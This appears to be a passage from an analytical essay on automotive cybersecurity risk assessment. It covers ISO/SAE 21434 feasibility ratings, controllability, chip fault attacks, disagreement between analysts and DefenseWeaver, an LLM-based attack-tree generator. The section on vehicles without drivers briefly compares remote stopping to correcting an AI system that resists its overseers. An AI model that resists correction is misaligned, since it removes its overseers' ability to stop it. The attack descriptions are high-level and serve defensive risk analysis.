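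Ezell objected, fairly, that toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The example still uses probability, since the figure of 576,000 is an expected value. It rules out only assigning probabilities to attacks without asking what the attacker will know when choosing. Brown and Cox go further and recommend planning for the worst case within a range of plausible probabilities, because the defender often cannot tell what research the attacker has done.

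### Keeping probabilities but modelling the choice

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), takes a middle position. The defender models the attacker's decision, using probability distributions to represent uncertainty about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The defender then draws many combinations from these distributions and works out the attacker's best choice for each. The share of draws in which an attack is the best choice gives its probability, and the defender uses these probabilities to choose a defence.

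Applied to the car with two paths, the method gives an answer between the two extremes. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a 70% chance that attackers have found out about the hardening of path A. Informed attackers compare 0.1 with 0.6 and choose path B. Uninformed attackers still believe that path A works 80% of the time, so they choose it and usually fail. The chance that an attack succeeds is:

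0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

The 70% is still a judgement, and if it is wrong, the result will be wrong too. But the manufacturer can investigate it, for example by checking whether anyone has published a description of the new protection. The calculation also quantifies the value of secrecy, since the success rate is only 0.1 if no attacker knows about the hardening.

The method still assumes that attackers choose whatever seems best to them. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) drops this assumption and assigns probabilities directly to the attacker's decisions, given what the defender has done. This allows for attackers who are clumsy or stuck in their habits, but it relies more on the defender's guess about them.

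### Attacks that nobody wants to make

EVITA's cautious assumption can overstate the risk of attacks that few people want to carry out. Damaging a stranger's brake hose takes simple tools and a few minutes under a parked car. The impact could be severe and the feasibility is high, which gives the maximum risk value of 5 on the example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434. Yet very few people do it, because they have no reason to and might go to prison. Henniger and colleagues excluded physical tampering with other people's cars from their analysis, since it doesn't depend on the new wireless connections and will probably always be possible. That suited their project, but it also removed some of the clearest examples of attacks that are easy but rare.

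Security analysts outside the car industry have run into the same difficulty. Methods that consider only vulnerability and consequence overstate unlikely attacks, especially where the adversary has little capability. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised a US bioterrorism assessment for paying little attention to what is known about adversaries' intentions and abilities, and wanted evidence that terrorists were planning such attacks. It argued that the assessment did not show how worried people should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats, including other infectious diseases. The National Research Council had nearly the opposite complaint, that analysts did not take terrorists' ability to choose seriously enough.

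How safe it is to assume that someone will attempt an attack depends largely on how many people could carry it out. If a million people could and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying, it is practically certain that at least one will. If only twenty organisations could and each is just as unlikely to try, the chance of an attempt is about 0.02%. The assumption therefore suits easy attacks on mass-produced cars much better than attacks that need a rare combination of skills and equipment. However, an organisation with such skills may be far more likely to try than a random member of the public, in which case the analyst needs to know its motive.

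Feasibility ratings also fail to capture deterrence. Deterrence plays no part in analysing the risk of accidents, as Brown and Cox note, but it matters for security because credible information about countermeasures can persuade attackers to give up. For example, a car maker might install a tamper-proof log that helps the police identify the culprit after an attack. The log wouldn't increase the time, expertise or equipment the attack requires, so the feasibility rating would barely change even if the log deterred most attackers.

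### Bringing the attacker back in

Two methods restore some of this information. In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) start with tampering, a type of attack that car owners do want to make on their own vehicles. Owners reprogram engine controllers for more power or disable emission filters to save money. Analysts who rate such an attack by the attack vector alone give it a low rating because it needs physical access, but owners already have that access and as much time as they need. Oberti and colleagues blame the fixed weights in ISO/SAE 21434, although the standard offers those weights only as examples.

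Their software searches Twitter for hashtags such as #dpfdelete and #chiptuning and scores each kind of tampering by the views and interactions the posts attract. It adjusts the feasibility weights for attacks the owner approves of, but keeps the standard weights for attacks by outsiders, because thieves and saboteurs seldom advertise on social media. For engine reprogramming, the adjustment raised the rating for physical attacks. When the team limited the search to recent posts, the order changed again, and attacks through the diagnostic port ranked highest.

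The framework also includes a financial estimate. In an example about excavators in Europe, the attack is disabling the diesel particulate filter, which removes soot from the exhaust. The team estimated that 1,406 owners might pay about €360 each for a device that does this, which makes a market of €506,160 a year. After unit costs, the seller keeps €310 per device. With three competing sellers, each can spend this much on developing the attack before it stops being profitable:

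1,406 × 310 ÷ 3 ≈ €145,286

Oberti and colleagues conclude that the filter's protection should withstand an attacker who invests up to that amount. This usefully connects motive with effort, but the figure is sensitive to its inputs. With a single seller, for example, it would be €435,860. They also acknowledge that attackers could plant misleading posts, and that the framework is preliminary and needs validation. Popularity on social media also reflects current habits, so it has the same weakness as the 90% and 10% in the example of the two paths. The shift towards the diagnostic port shows how quickly such habits can change. Repeating the search will detect a change only after attackers have made it.

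ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has a broader method for whole sectors of the economy, meant for people who draft cybersecurity certification schemes. *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments* (Andrukiewicz, Atallah et al., 2021) asks them to list the types of attacker that might target a sector, along with their objectives, motivation and means. Assessors combine this intelligence with experience of past incidents and of similar attacks elsewhere, and choose one of five levels of probability, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain".

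At this stage, when assessors decide which risks matter, ENISA's method relies mainly on motive. If a state or another sophisticated adversary has a strong reason to attack, assessors should expect it to develop the means, so they need only a rough idea of its present abilities. They use attack potential, or the effort an attack takes, later, when they decide how strong the protection of each component must be. ISO/SAE 21434 uses its feasibility rating for both decisions.

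Andrukiewicz and colleagues warn, though, that estimates of low probabilities are prone to error, and they assign the highest of five risk classes to any catastrophic incident, even a highly unlikely one. An attacker's apparent lack of motive therefore cannot lower the class for the worst harms, and the result is much the same as under EVITA's assumption. Motive can still affect the class for lesser harms, where assessors can draw on what known types of attacker have wanted and done before. They would have no such record for a new kind of adversary, which is one reason it is hard to estimate whether an AI system will attempt harm.

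## Does attack feasibility also replace controllability?

Attack feasibility roughly replaces exposure, because an attacker can choose when to attack, but it does not replace controllability, even though ISO 26262 has three parameters and ISO/SAE 21434 has only two. Controllability describes what people can still do after something has gone wrong, while a feasibility rating covers only what the attacker has to do first.

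### Where the attack path ends

ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example about forged braking messages, reproduced on Vicky's Page, a personal website that carries much of the standard's text. The attacker breaks into the telematics unit, which connects the car to the mobile network, and from there into the gateway, which then forwards malicious braking requests. The damage scenario is a rear-end collision at high speed. Between the braking request and the collision, one of the drivers may have a second or two to prevent the crash. Neither the attack path nor the damage scenario covers that interval, because the path ends when the gateway forwards the request and the scenario already includes the collision.

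All five factors of attack potential concern the attack only up to the point where it works. Elapsed time is the time the attacker needs, regardless of how long the driver has to react. Expertise and knowledge are the attacker's, so the scores don't change if the driver has no idea why the car is braking. Equipment means the attacker's tools, so a backup brake doesn't count. The window of opportunity is access to the car before the attack works. Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022), in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, likewise describe feasibility as how feasible it is for the attacker to complete each step and compromise the asset.

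Detection has a limited effect on the rating. If an owner is likely to find and remove a device on the diagnostic port before the attack works, the attacker has a narrower window of opportunity and the attack path scores more points. The score doesn't change if the owner notices only when the car starts braking.

The standard covers response and recovery in other clauses, on monitoring, incident response and software updates. A manufacturer mostly does this work over days or months. An update protects cars that the attacker has not yet reached, but it comes too late to help a driver whose brakes have just locked on.

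### EVITA's controllability class

The EVITA team used effort to estimate the probability of a successful attack, but they did not think it could also represent the driver's response. For threats to safety, they added a controllability class based on a 2008 draft of ISO 26262. Henniger and colleagues define four classes:

| Class | Can people avoid an accident? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Normally possible with a normal human response |
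| 2 | Difficult, but usually possible with a sensible response |
| 3 | Very difficult, though an experienced person may keep some control in favourable circumstances |
| 4 | No human response can influence the situation |

A lookup table combines this class (C) with the severity of the harm (S, from 1 to 4) and the attack probability (P, from 1 to 5). The entries in the table all follow one formula:

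R = S + P + C − 4

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 7 count as "7+", the label for risks unlikely to be acceptable. One class of controllability adds as much to the result as one class of severity or attack probability. An attack with the highest severity and the highest probability gets a risk level of 6 if drivers can easily cope and 7+ if they can do little or nothing. For privacy, financial and operational risks, the team always used the values for C = 1.

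For the earlier example of a faked braking event nearby, the easiest method of unauthorised braking, the formula gives a level of 2 + 4 + 2 − 4 = 4. The level would be 3 if drivers could easily avoid an accident and 6 if they could do nothing.

The example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 does not include whether drivers can easily cope. An attack probability of 4 corresponds to high feasibility, so if the company rates the impact as major, the risk value is 4 out of 5 either way.

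Abouelnaga and Jakobs applied EVITA's method to attacks on speed limits. In one attack, roadside equipment sends cars a false limit, which confuses drivers and may cause light or moderate injuries in several vehicles. They rate both severity and controllability 2. In another, the attacker raises the limit that the equipment enforces. This could severely injure several people, including pedestrians, and drivers have poor control over the outcome, so both ratings are 3. If each attack had the highest probability, 5, the risk levels would be 5 and 7. Severity and controllability each account for one level of that difference.

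A weakness of EVITA's scheme is that the team estimated controllability once for each attack goal and used that estimate for every method of reaching the goal. The other two methods of unauthorised braking are to corrupt the controller for the chassis and safety systems (attack probability 2) and to corrupt the sensors that monitor the car's surroundings (1). In controllability class 2, their risk levels are 2 and 1, compared with 4 for the fake event. But someone who controls the chassis controller may also be able to stop the driver from cancelling the braking, which would put this method in controllability class 4 and raise its risk level from 2 to 4.

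### What ISO/SAE 21434 requires

ISO/SAE define cybersecurity risk only in terms of attack feasibility and impact, so controllability can affect the risk value only if analysts include it in one of those two.

Controllability fits more naturally under impact. The standard defines impact as an estimate of the "magnitude of damage or physical harm" from a damage scenario, and one could argue that the expected harm is lower if most drivers can avoid the crash. According to the text on Vicky's Page, analysts must base the safety rating on clause 6.4.3 of ISO 26262-3, which covers the classification of hazardous events in general, including their severity, exposure and controllability. The requirement therefore neither demands a controllability rating nor rules one out. According to a note, companies can reuse their functional-safety evaluation for the safety rating. They may also use their own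 impact scales if they map them to the standard's four levels.

In practice, methods of this kind have tended to take only severity from ISO 26262, as HEAVENS did. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, a help page for analysis software, lists the HEAVENS safety values as 0 for no injury, 10 for light and moderate injuries, 100 for severe but probably survivable injuries, and 1,000 for injuries that are or may be fatal. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) states that the method in ISO/SAE 21434 "omits the human controllability factor". That is a fair description of the standard's parameters, but a company that builds controllability into its own impact scale would not obviously violate the requirement.

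Leaving controllability out affects which countermeasures look worthwhile. Suppose an attack that triggers false braking has a severe impact and medium feasibility, which gives a risk value of 4. The manufacturer redesigns the system so that the driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, and nine drivers in ten do so in time. The attack takes as much effort as before, so feasibility is still medium. If the impact rating reflects only how bad a collision would be, it is still severe, and the risk value remains 4 even though the redesign prevents nine crashes in ten. A manufacturer that goes by the risk value alone would have more reason to spend the money on making the attack harder.

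### When the attacker interferes with the response

There is a reasonable case for leaving controllability out anyway. In a safety analysis, the driver can usually cope with a failure because the rest of the car still works. If the power steering fails by chance, the brakes are very unlikely to fail in the same minute, but an attacker can disable both. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues, 2023) cites Miller and Valasek, who remotely took over the brakes and steering of a Jeep Cherokee. An attacker could also mislead the driver, for example with a false warning that makes someone stop in the fast lane. Analysts who copy the controllability class from the safety analysis would therefore underestimate the risk, much as they would by copying exposure.

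This argument shows that controllability depends on the attack, but not that it is always zero. The same review cites a demonstration in which Yan and colleagues blinded a Tesla's sensors. Such an attack is dangerous if the car is driving itself, but a driver who is watching the road can still see, steer and brake. If analysts give it the same risk value as an attack that also disables the brakes, the rating no longer reflects how much control the driver still has.

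Interfering with the driver's response also tends to take extra work, which a feasibility rating can measure. Suppose the driver in the false braking example can override the braking by pressing the accelerator. Sending false data through an in-car interface scores 14 points, or medium feasibility. If disabling the override as well requires malicious code on a controller, that attack scores 41 points, or very low feasibility. Analysts can treat these as two separate threat scenarios. The scenario with the override disabled has a severe impact and very low feasibility, so its risk value is 2.

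The scenario in which the override still works is harder to rate. Most drivers will cancel the braking, but one in ten will not, and some of those will crash. If the analysts rate the impact by the worst outcome, it is severe and the risk value is 4, as if the override did not exist. If they rate it by the usual outcome, it may be only moderate, which gives a risk value of 2 and ignores the drivers who crash. The impact scale has no level for a severe harm that people usually avoid, and this is the information that a controllability class supplies. Feasibility can therefore replace the part of controllability that an attacker can change with more effort, but not the part that depends on how well people react.

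How much the remaining part matters depends on the scale of the attack. If nine in ten drivers can keep control and someone attacks a single car, there is a 10% chance that its driver loses control. If someone attacks 22 cars, the chance that at least one driver loses control is about 90%, and if they attack 10,000, about 1,000 drivers will. Controllability still reduces the number of crashes by a factor of ten, which is a large benefit, but when many cars are attacked it no longer makes it unlikely that at least one will crash.

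An attacker who tries repeatedly on the same car can wait out low exposure, because the dangerous situation will eventually occur, but controllability is harder to overcome this way because a failed attempt warns the driver. Someone whose car has braked hard for no reason may switch off the assistance system or take the car to a garage, so the attacker may not get 21 more attempts. An attack that leaves no trace, or that kills on the first attempt, gives no such warning. Ideally, a controllability class would also account for whether an attack gives a warning, but neither the ISO 26262 classes nor EVITA's do.

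### Methods that bring controllability back

Few security methods include the driver's response. Benyahya and colleagues review 19 automotive methods published between 2014 and 2022, and only four have some form of controllability as a parameter: RACE (an extension of EVITA), SARA, TARA+ and VeRA. Benyahya and colleagues describe controllability as optional. A fifth method, PIER, has a parameter for recovery, which is the ability of critical components to resume working quickly after an attack. PIER's developers tested it only on paper, with scenarios about software updates and collision avoidance.

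Much of this work concerns cars that partly drive themselves, because the driver's role changes with the level of automation. SAE International numbers these levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives or supervises at all times. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive itself anywhere.

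*TARA+* (Bolovinou, Atmaca et al., 2019) presents a method designed for level 3. Its impact calculation includes how far the driver, the automated driving system or both could control the effects of an attack. The paper applies the method to two functions, Urban Chauffeur and Highway Chauffeur, and includes attacks on things outside the car, such as changes to road infrastructure. Rating the controllability of each attack is a sensible answer to the objection that an attacker can interfere with the response, because an attack that disables the brakes can get a worse rating than one that leaves them working. It also lets a manufacturer lower the impact rating by improving the override, since that makes attacks more controllable.

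Benyahya and colleagues (2025) criticise TARA+ for assuming that a driver can intervene, which excludes automation levels 4 and 5. Their method, TARA 2.0, puts the human response into the feasibility rating instead. It adds the automation level to the usual five factors, scores each of the six from 0 to 3, and sums the scores. A lower total means an easier attack. They reason that an attack is more likely to succeed if no driver or remote operator is there to react. In one of their examples, the feasibility of feeding false satellite-positioning data into the car's internal network could be medium on a level 4 car and high on a level 5 car.

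The extra score for automation level is useful for comparing a level 4 shuttle with a level 5 one, but less so for ranking attacks on the same vehicle. Every attack on a vehicle gets the same automation score, even one that cuts the link to the remote operator, so adding the score doesn't change the ranking. The total also combines the difficulty of the attack with the protection a remote operator provides. A manufacturer could lower the feasibility rating by hiring a remote operator, although the attacker would need no more time, skill or equipment. If a supplier has to meet a target for attack feasibility, the car maker would want to know which kind of protection it is getting.

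VeRA combines attack probability, severity and human control. It gives human control the same value at automation levels 3, 4 and 5, even though a level 3 car has someone ready to take over and a level 5 car may have nobody.

### When nobody is driving

For malfunctions, engineers often handle the missing driver by assuming the worst controllability class, C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that controllability will generally rise to C3 from automation level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to take control, for example due to a disability or a lack of driver training. If controllability is always C3, it doesn't help rank hazards, just as an exposure class that never changes doesn't.

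But people other than the driver can also respond. ISO 26262 also counts passengers and people near the vehicle, and FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a glossary on automated driving, notes that external measures may help them. A pedestrian can step back from a car that is behaving strangely if the behaviour is visible early enough.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* turns this idea into a formula for cars above level 2. The formula takes a class from 0 to 3 for transferability, which covers control from within the vehicle, and adds a penalty if people outside cannot predict what the car will do, up to a maximum total of 3. For example, a transferability class of 1 and a penalty of 1 give a controllability class of 2. The formula is meant for functional safety, but an attacker could worsen both inputs by blocking the transfer of control and making the car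 move erratically.

SARA, one of the four methods in the 2023 review, rates how well the automated driving system can control the situation on its own. After an attack on its sensors, a level 4 car may have help from a remote or on-board operator to stop safely, but a level 5 car has to do so by itself. Benyahya and colleagues conclude that a risk that is low at level 3 may be high at level 4 and higher still at level 5, and that controllability needs different treatment at levels 4 and 5.

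A rating for the vehicle's own response is reliable only to the extent that the response is independent of the attack. If an attacker blinds a camera, the driving system may notice that its sensors disagree and pull over, but a driving system that the attacker has taken over might not stop the car. A remote operator has a similar problem if the stop command travels over a network the attacker has entered, and so do people who try to correct an AI system that resists them. For both vehicles and AI systems, the analyst has to establish whether the means of stopping the system works independently of whatever has gone wrong, which the five feasibility factors do not measure.

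## How far can attack feasibility ratings be trusted?

The rating an attack receives depends on which method the analysts use, what they assume about the attacker and when they do the work. Breier and Hou examined how the method affects the ratings of attacks against the chips inside a car's control units. These chips check that the software is genuine when a control unit starts up or receives new software. In one attack, a well-timed electromagnetic pulse can make the chip skip this check, letting the attacker run altered software.

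The attack-vector method and the CVSS formula both rate the pulse attack's feasibility very low because it needs physical access. On the example risk matrix, such an attack never gets a risk value above 2, however bad the consequences. A key that anyone could read through an open debug port therefore gets the same rating as an equally valuable key in a chip that has passed an independent evaluation.

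The points method has no such ceiling, but it can give the pulse attack any of the four ratings:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to try it, with own car or a spare unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower with own car or a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
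| Follower with brief access to someone else's car | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

The chip is the same in every row. The first attacker may spend months searching for the right place and moment for the pulse, while a follower, who repeats a method others have published, needs at most a week. If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 depending on the row.

Other attacks on chips vary less. Reading data through an open debug port scores between 3 and 13 in the same four situations, so its feasibility is always high. Two attacks that disturb a chip's supply voltage or measure its power consumption score between 8 and 18, so their feasibility is high or medium.

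Some of this variation is legitimate, because a thief has a harder task than an owner and the first attacker has a harder one than the tenth. But if two teams assume different attackers and neither records the assumption, their ratings can differ by three levels for no visible reason. The narrow rating bands make this likely. Medium covers six points and low covers five, but moving from a first attacker to a follower can remove 16 points, and changing who has access can add 10.

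The two simpler methods avoid this disagreement only because they leave the chip out of the rating. Breier and Hou collected ten published attacks on car parts, from keyless entry systems to the computer of an electric car. In one of them, researchers extracted the complete software of an instrument cluster in about three days. All ten attacks succeeded, but they needed physical access, so both simpler methods would rate their feasibility very low. In Breier and Hou's experience, many companies act only on risk values of 3 or more. Such a company would have required no protection against any of the ten attacks. The sample contains only successful attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how often a very low rating is wrong, but it does show that the need for physical access is, by itself, a poor reason for a very low rating.

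Costantino and colleagues cite an earlier study of Annex G, whose author found that the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable and that companies could make misinformed decisions as a result.

Companies that use a method from outside Annex G have the same problem. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting tested whether the HEAVENS method can replace the points method. They compared the two on all 256 combinations of expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, and reported the same rating for 189 of them and a one-level difference for the rest. HEAVENS has no factor for time, so they calculated the time score as half the sum of the other four, which removes one of the main ways the two methods could disagree.

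Even so, their own rules produce larger differences than they report. For example, an attack that needs an expert, confidential information, easy access and specialised equipment scores 18 points on those four factors. The calculated time adds 9, and the total of 27 means very low feasibility. The same attack scores 6 points in HEAVENS, which they translate as medium. The figure of 189 is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equivalent.

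The point table itself differs between publications. For an attack that takes up to six months, Breier and Hou give 17 points for time, as the older EVITA scale does. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10, and Röttgermann and colleagues give 4 in a table they attribute to the standard. With these values, the first attacker in the table above would score 27, 20 or 14, which means very low, low or medium feasibility. An analyst who copies the points from a paper instead of the standard could be wrong by two levels before making any judgement.

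### No credit without evidence

Breier and Hou point out that a very low feasibility rating for an attack on a chip amounts to a claim that the chip is hard to attack, whether or not anyone has checked. They propose that, until analysts have evidence of the chip's resistance, they should assume an attacker who follows a known method and needs at most a week. If many cars share the secret that the chip protects, analysts should also assume unlimited access, because the attacker can buy a spare unit and work on it in a laboratory.

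The evidence required depends on what the attack would achieve. If the impact is negligible, or if an easier attack that nobody can prevent would do the same damage, the analysts need only record why the chip needs no special evidence. If the impact is major or severe but confined to one car, they need a documented evaluation, such as a summary from the supplier. If the impact is major or severe and the attack also exposes a secret shared by many cars or defeats a check that other protections depend on, they need test results they can review themselves. A published attack on a similar chip raises the requirement from documents to tests.

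Suppose a chip holds keys that are unique to one car and protect messages between the car's control units, and losing the keys would have a severe impact. An attack that reads the keys from the chip's power consumption scores 8 points if there is no evidence of how difficult it is, which gives high feasibility and a risk value of 5. In Breier and Hou's example, the supplier provides an evaluation showing that the attack would take an expert up to six months. This raises the score to 27, which lowers the risk value to 2.

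Protections often fail when someone tests them, so a description of the chip's protections would not have been enough. In one published evaluation, a simple error check was useless against laser attacks because a laser typically flips several neighbouring bits at once. Safety certification cannot replace testing either, since researchers have disrupted chips certified to ASIL D, the highest safety level.

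In a model gateway design, all seven physical attack paths had a risk value of 1 or 2 when rated by attack vector. Applying the rule raised four of them to 4 and one to 5, so a company with a threshold of 3 would have to act on those five.

The rule makes it harder to underestimate a chip attack, but it may well make companies overestimate some. A sturdy chip that nobody has tested gets the same rating as a weak one. Breier and Hou acknowledge that they cannot detect this error from their ten published attacks, because the set includes no chips that would have resisted. They also derived the default scores themselves and expect that other analysts might choose different ones. They have not tested whether independent teams using the method reach the same ratings.

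### When analysts disagree

*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first months of applying the standard at a company that supplies car makers directly. Breier and Hou summarise the paper as concluding that the points method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. The supplier's analysts had particular trouble with the window of opportunity, which different people understood very differently, and they proposed modified scales.

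This is one company's experience, but others have had similar trouble. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) draws on several years of industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. Most companies use their own adaptation of the method. The two main sources of problems were inconsistent evaluation and the industry's complex supply chain, in which each supplier may rate its own part with a different template.

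Security experts can differ widely in how hard they judge an attack to be. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), an experiment from outside the car industry, 39 security experts in seven groups ranked ten ways of attacking a system from easiest to hardest. They broadly agreed that one of the ten was easy, but individual answers varied so much that a single expert might have given it any rank from 1 to 10. Members also agreed more closely in some groups than in others. A company that relies on one analyst therefore takes a bigger risk than one that pools several opinions.

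Analysts agree much more closely if someone settles the assumptions first. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, includes a test with eight raters from universities and industry. They used the same detailed questionnaire, practised on two examples and rated each threat for a system design chosen in advance. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time, and the raters matched the original assessment in 111 of 120 cases. The 92% includes agreement by chance, and the bands measure overall severity, not just attack effort. Still, the result suggests that much of the inconsistency in car companies' ratings comes from unstated assumptions. Companies could fix this by agreeing on who the attacker is and what access they have before anyone assigns points. The ratings could still be wrong, since raters can share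 a mistake.

The window of opportunity is hard to fix in this way, because a moving car's exposure to an attacker changes from second to second. Suppose an attack over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, works within 50 metres. A car that passes a parked attacker at 110 km/h is in range for about three seconds. If the attacker instead overtakes the car on a motorway at only 5 km/h more than its speed, it is in range for over a minute. EVITA's definition counts any access of up to a day as easy, so both cases get the same rating.

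In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating this factor by simulating traffic instead of asking experts. According to Breier and Hou, Kamtam and colleagues found that the existing factor does not even separate remote attacks from physical ones. They modelled a Bluetooth attack with one attacker and one target in two scenarios on different UK motorways. Their framework combines prior information with the simulated data to estimate the probability that the attack succeeds.

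The main result is the framework. The case study covers one pair of cars and one radio technology, which is enough to show that the calculation works but too narrow to give general values for the window of opportunity. Someone also has to choose the attacker's route and the traffic conditions, so part of the expert judgement moves from the rating to the inputs. These inputs are still easier to check than an analyst's sense of what counts as "moderate" access.

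### What adding the points assumes

Analysts who agree on every factor can still get a misleading total. The levels of each factor are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. An expert knows more than a proficient person, but nobody has measured how much harder an expert is to find. Analysts who add the points assume that such differences have been measured. They treat needing a proficient attacker and needing restricted information as equal obstacles, because each adds 3 points.

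The sum behind an ASIL is better justified than the sum of attack potential points, because neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability differ by a factor of about ten. The attack potential points have no comparable unit. Röttgermann and colleagues plotted them and described the pattern as "somehow diffuse", because the points for some factors rise almost in a straight line and those for others rise in a curve.

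The number of points given to each level can determine which of two attacks looks easier. Suppose attack A takes up to six months but needs only a layman with public information, ordinary tools and unlimited access. It scores 17 points and has medium feasibility. Attack B takes up to a week and needs a proficient person, restricted information, easy access and specialised equipment. It scores 12 and has high feasibility. If every step up a level counted as one point instead, A would score 3 and B would score 5, so B would look harder. Both scales keep the levels in the same order, and nothing in the levels shows which scale is right.

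Adding the factor scores can also inflate the total by counting the same obstacle twice, because the factors often occur together. Experts in attacking chips probably own the equipment for it, so a path that needs both is not much harder than one that needs only the expertise. HEAVENS leaves out elapsed time for a related reason.

Analysts can sometimes rank attacks without adding up the points. Breier and Hou compare two attack paths factor by factor. If one path is no harder than the other on any of the five factors and can cause at least as much damage, it is the more urgent one, whatever the point totals. In the gateway example, engineers should therefore close the open debug port before they pay to test the harder attacks on the same secret code. The comparison is reliable because it uses only the order of the levels. However, it cannot rank attacks A and B, because A needs more time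 than B but less of everything else.

### Can software rate attacks better?

Software can at least apply the same rules every time. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes a method that rates feasibility by adding the values for likelihood of attack and skills required in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. Its results differed slightly from the worked examples in ISO/SAE 21434 in one scenario. Two analysts who pick the same catalogue entry will always get the same rating, but the entry describes a general type of attack and contains nothing about the particular car. The likelihood value also makes the rating depend on an estimate of how often people attack, which the standard leaves out of feasibility.

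*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, which is built on a large language model and takes the particular car into account. Engineers enter a detailed model of the car's system, including software versions and interfaces, and the threat that concerns them. One software agent proposes attacks on each component, a second joins them into an attack tree, and a third scores every step on the five factors and calculates the risk value.

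Seven security professionals compared the system's attack trees with trees drawn by human experts for four car components, a drone and a ship's navigation system. The reviewers had drawn the human trees themselves, but nobody scored their own. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Criterion | DefenseWeaver | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Absence of redundant steps | 3.67 | 3.70 |
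| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |

DefenseWeaver took 0.43 minutes per case, compared with 36.12 minutes for the experts. Yang and colleagues also report that companies including the car maker Xiaomi have used DefenseWeaver to generate more than 8,200 attack trees.

These figures are good evidence that the system finds attack paths quickly, but none of the five criteria concerns the feasibility ratings. The closest thing to a test of the ratings comes from four projects on real cars, in which the team tried attack paths that the system had rated medium or high. The team reports confirming 11 paths, but in two of them it connected to a chip's debug port and then could not read the chip's software because the chip was protected. Because the team tested no paths rated below medium, the results can't show whether the system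 makes the more dangerous mistake of giving an easy attack a low rating.

One pair of cases does suggest that software can improve on careless human ratings. Two cars had the same attack route, from the entertainment unit through the gateway to the unit that controls the doors. DefenseWeaver rated the attack's feasibility as medium for the first car, whose gateway ran an outdated encryption library, and high for the second, whose gateway had an exposed debugging interface. The human experts treated the cars too much alike and missed the interface.

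The scores still come from people, because the system rates each step by looking up similar attacks in a library that started with about 5,000 expert ratings. The system may therefore repeat those experts' errors. It also takes only the highest score for each factor along a path, so it can underrate the effort of a long attack, much as EVITA's rule for necessary steps does.

### How ratings age

A rating that was right when engineers designed a car can be wrong a few years later. The pulse attack's rating falls from 27 points to 11 when someone publishes the method, because an attacker who follows it needs a week instead of months. Breier and Hou point out that cars can stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves plenty of time for someone to publish an attack.

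Encryption weakens with time too. RSA, a widely used method, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its prime factors. Security standards once allowed 1024-bit RSA keys but now require longer ones, because computers and factoring methods have improved. If an older car checks its software updates with a 1024-bit key, its maker has to reassess how feasible it is to forge an update, even though the car hasn't changed.

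Until recently, an attacker could usually avoid months of work only if someone else had already done it and shared the results. Capable AI models can now do some of that work on request. This help would mainly reduce the expertise and time an attack needs. It would affect the window of opportunity less, because many attacks still require someone to reach the car.

A rough calculation shows how much such changes could matter. Overwriting a control unit's software with malicious code scored 41 points on the EVITA team's estimates. If AI cut the time needed from six months to a week, the total would fall to 25, which is still very low feasibility. If AI also let a layman do the work of an expert, the total would fall to 19, which is medium feasibility, and the risk value for a severe impact would rise from 2 to 4. Almost all the remaining points come from the need for confidential information,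 a month of access and bespoke equipment, which a model cannot supply simply by working faster.

There is little evidence from cars. The nearest example is DefenseWeaver, which used GPT-4, a much older model than current ones, to plan attacks that worked on real vehicles. But the car makers supplied detailed descriptions of their systems, and people carried out the attacks. The project therefore shows that AI can speed up the planning, but not how long an outsider with a current model would need for a complete attack.

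Manufacturers can correct outdated ratings only if they notice that something has changed. UN Regulation No. 155 requires them to keep the risk assessment current, but Grimm and colleagues found that ISO/SAE 21434 is not explicit about how to do this. The standard applies the analysis in the concept phase and mentions only in a side note that companies can update threat scenarios later.

One proposal is a permanent process that checks the analysis against what the company learns after the car goes on sale. When someone discovers a weakness, analysts check whether it belongs to a known attack path. If it does, they update the feasibility and risk ratings where necessary. If it doesn't, they have overlooked a threat. After an incident, they check the damage scenarios in a similar way. Once each case is closed, a review compares the assumptions about how difficult and how frequent attacks are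 with what happened.

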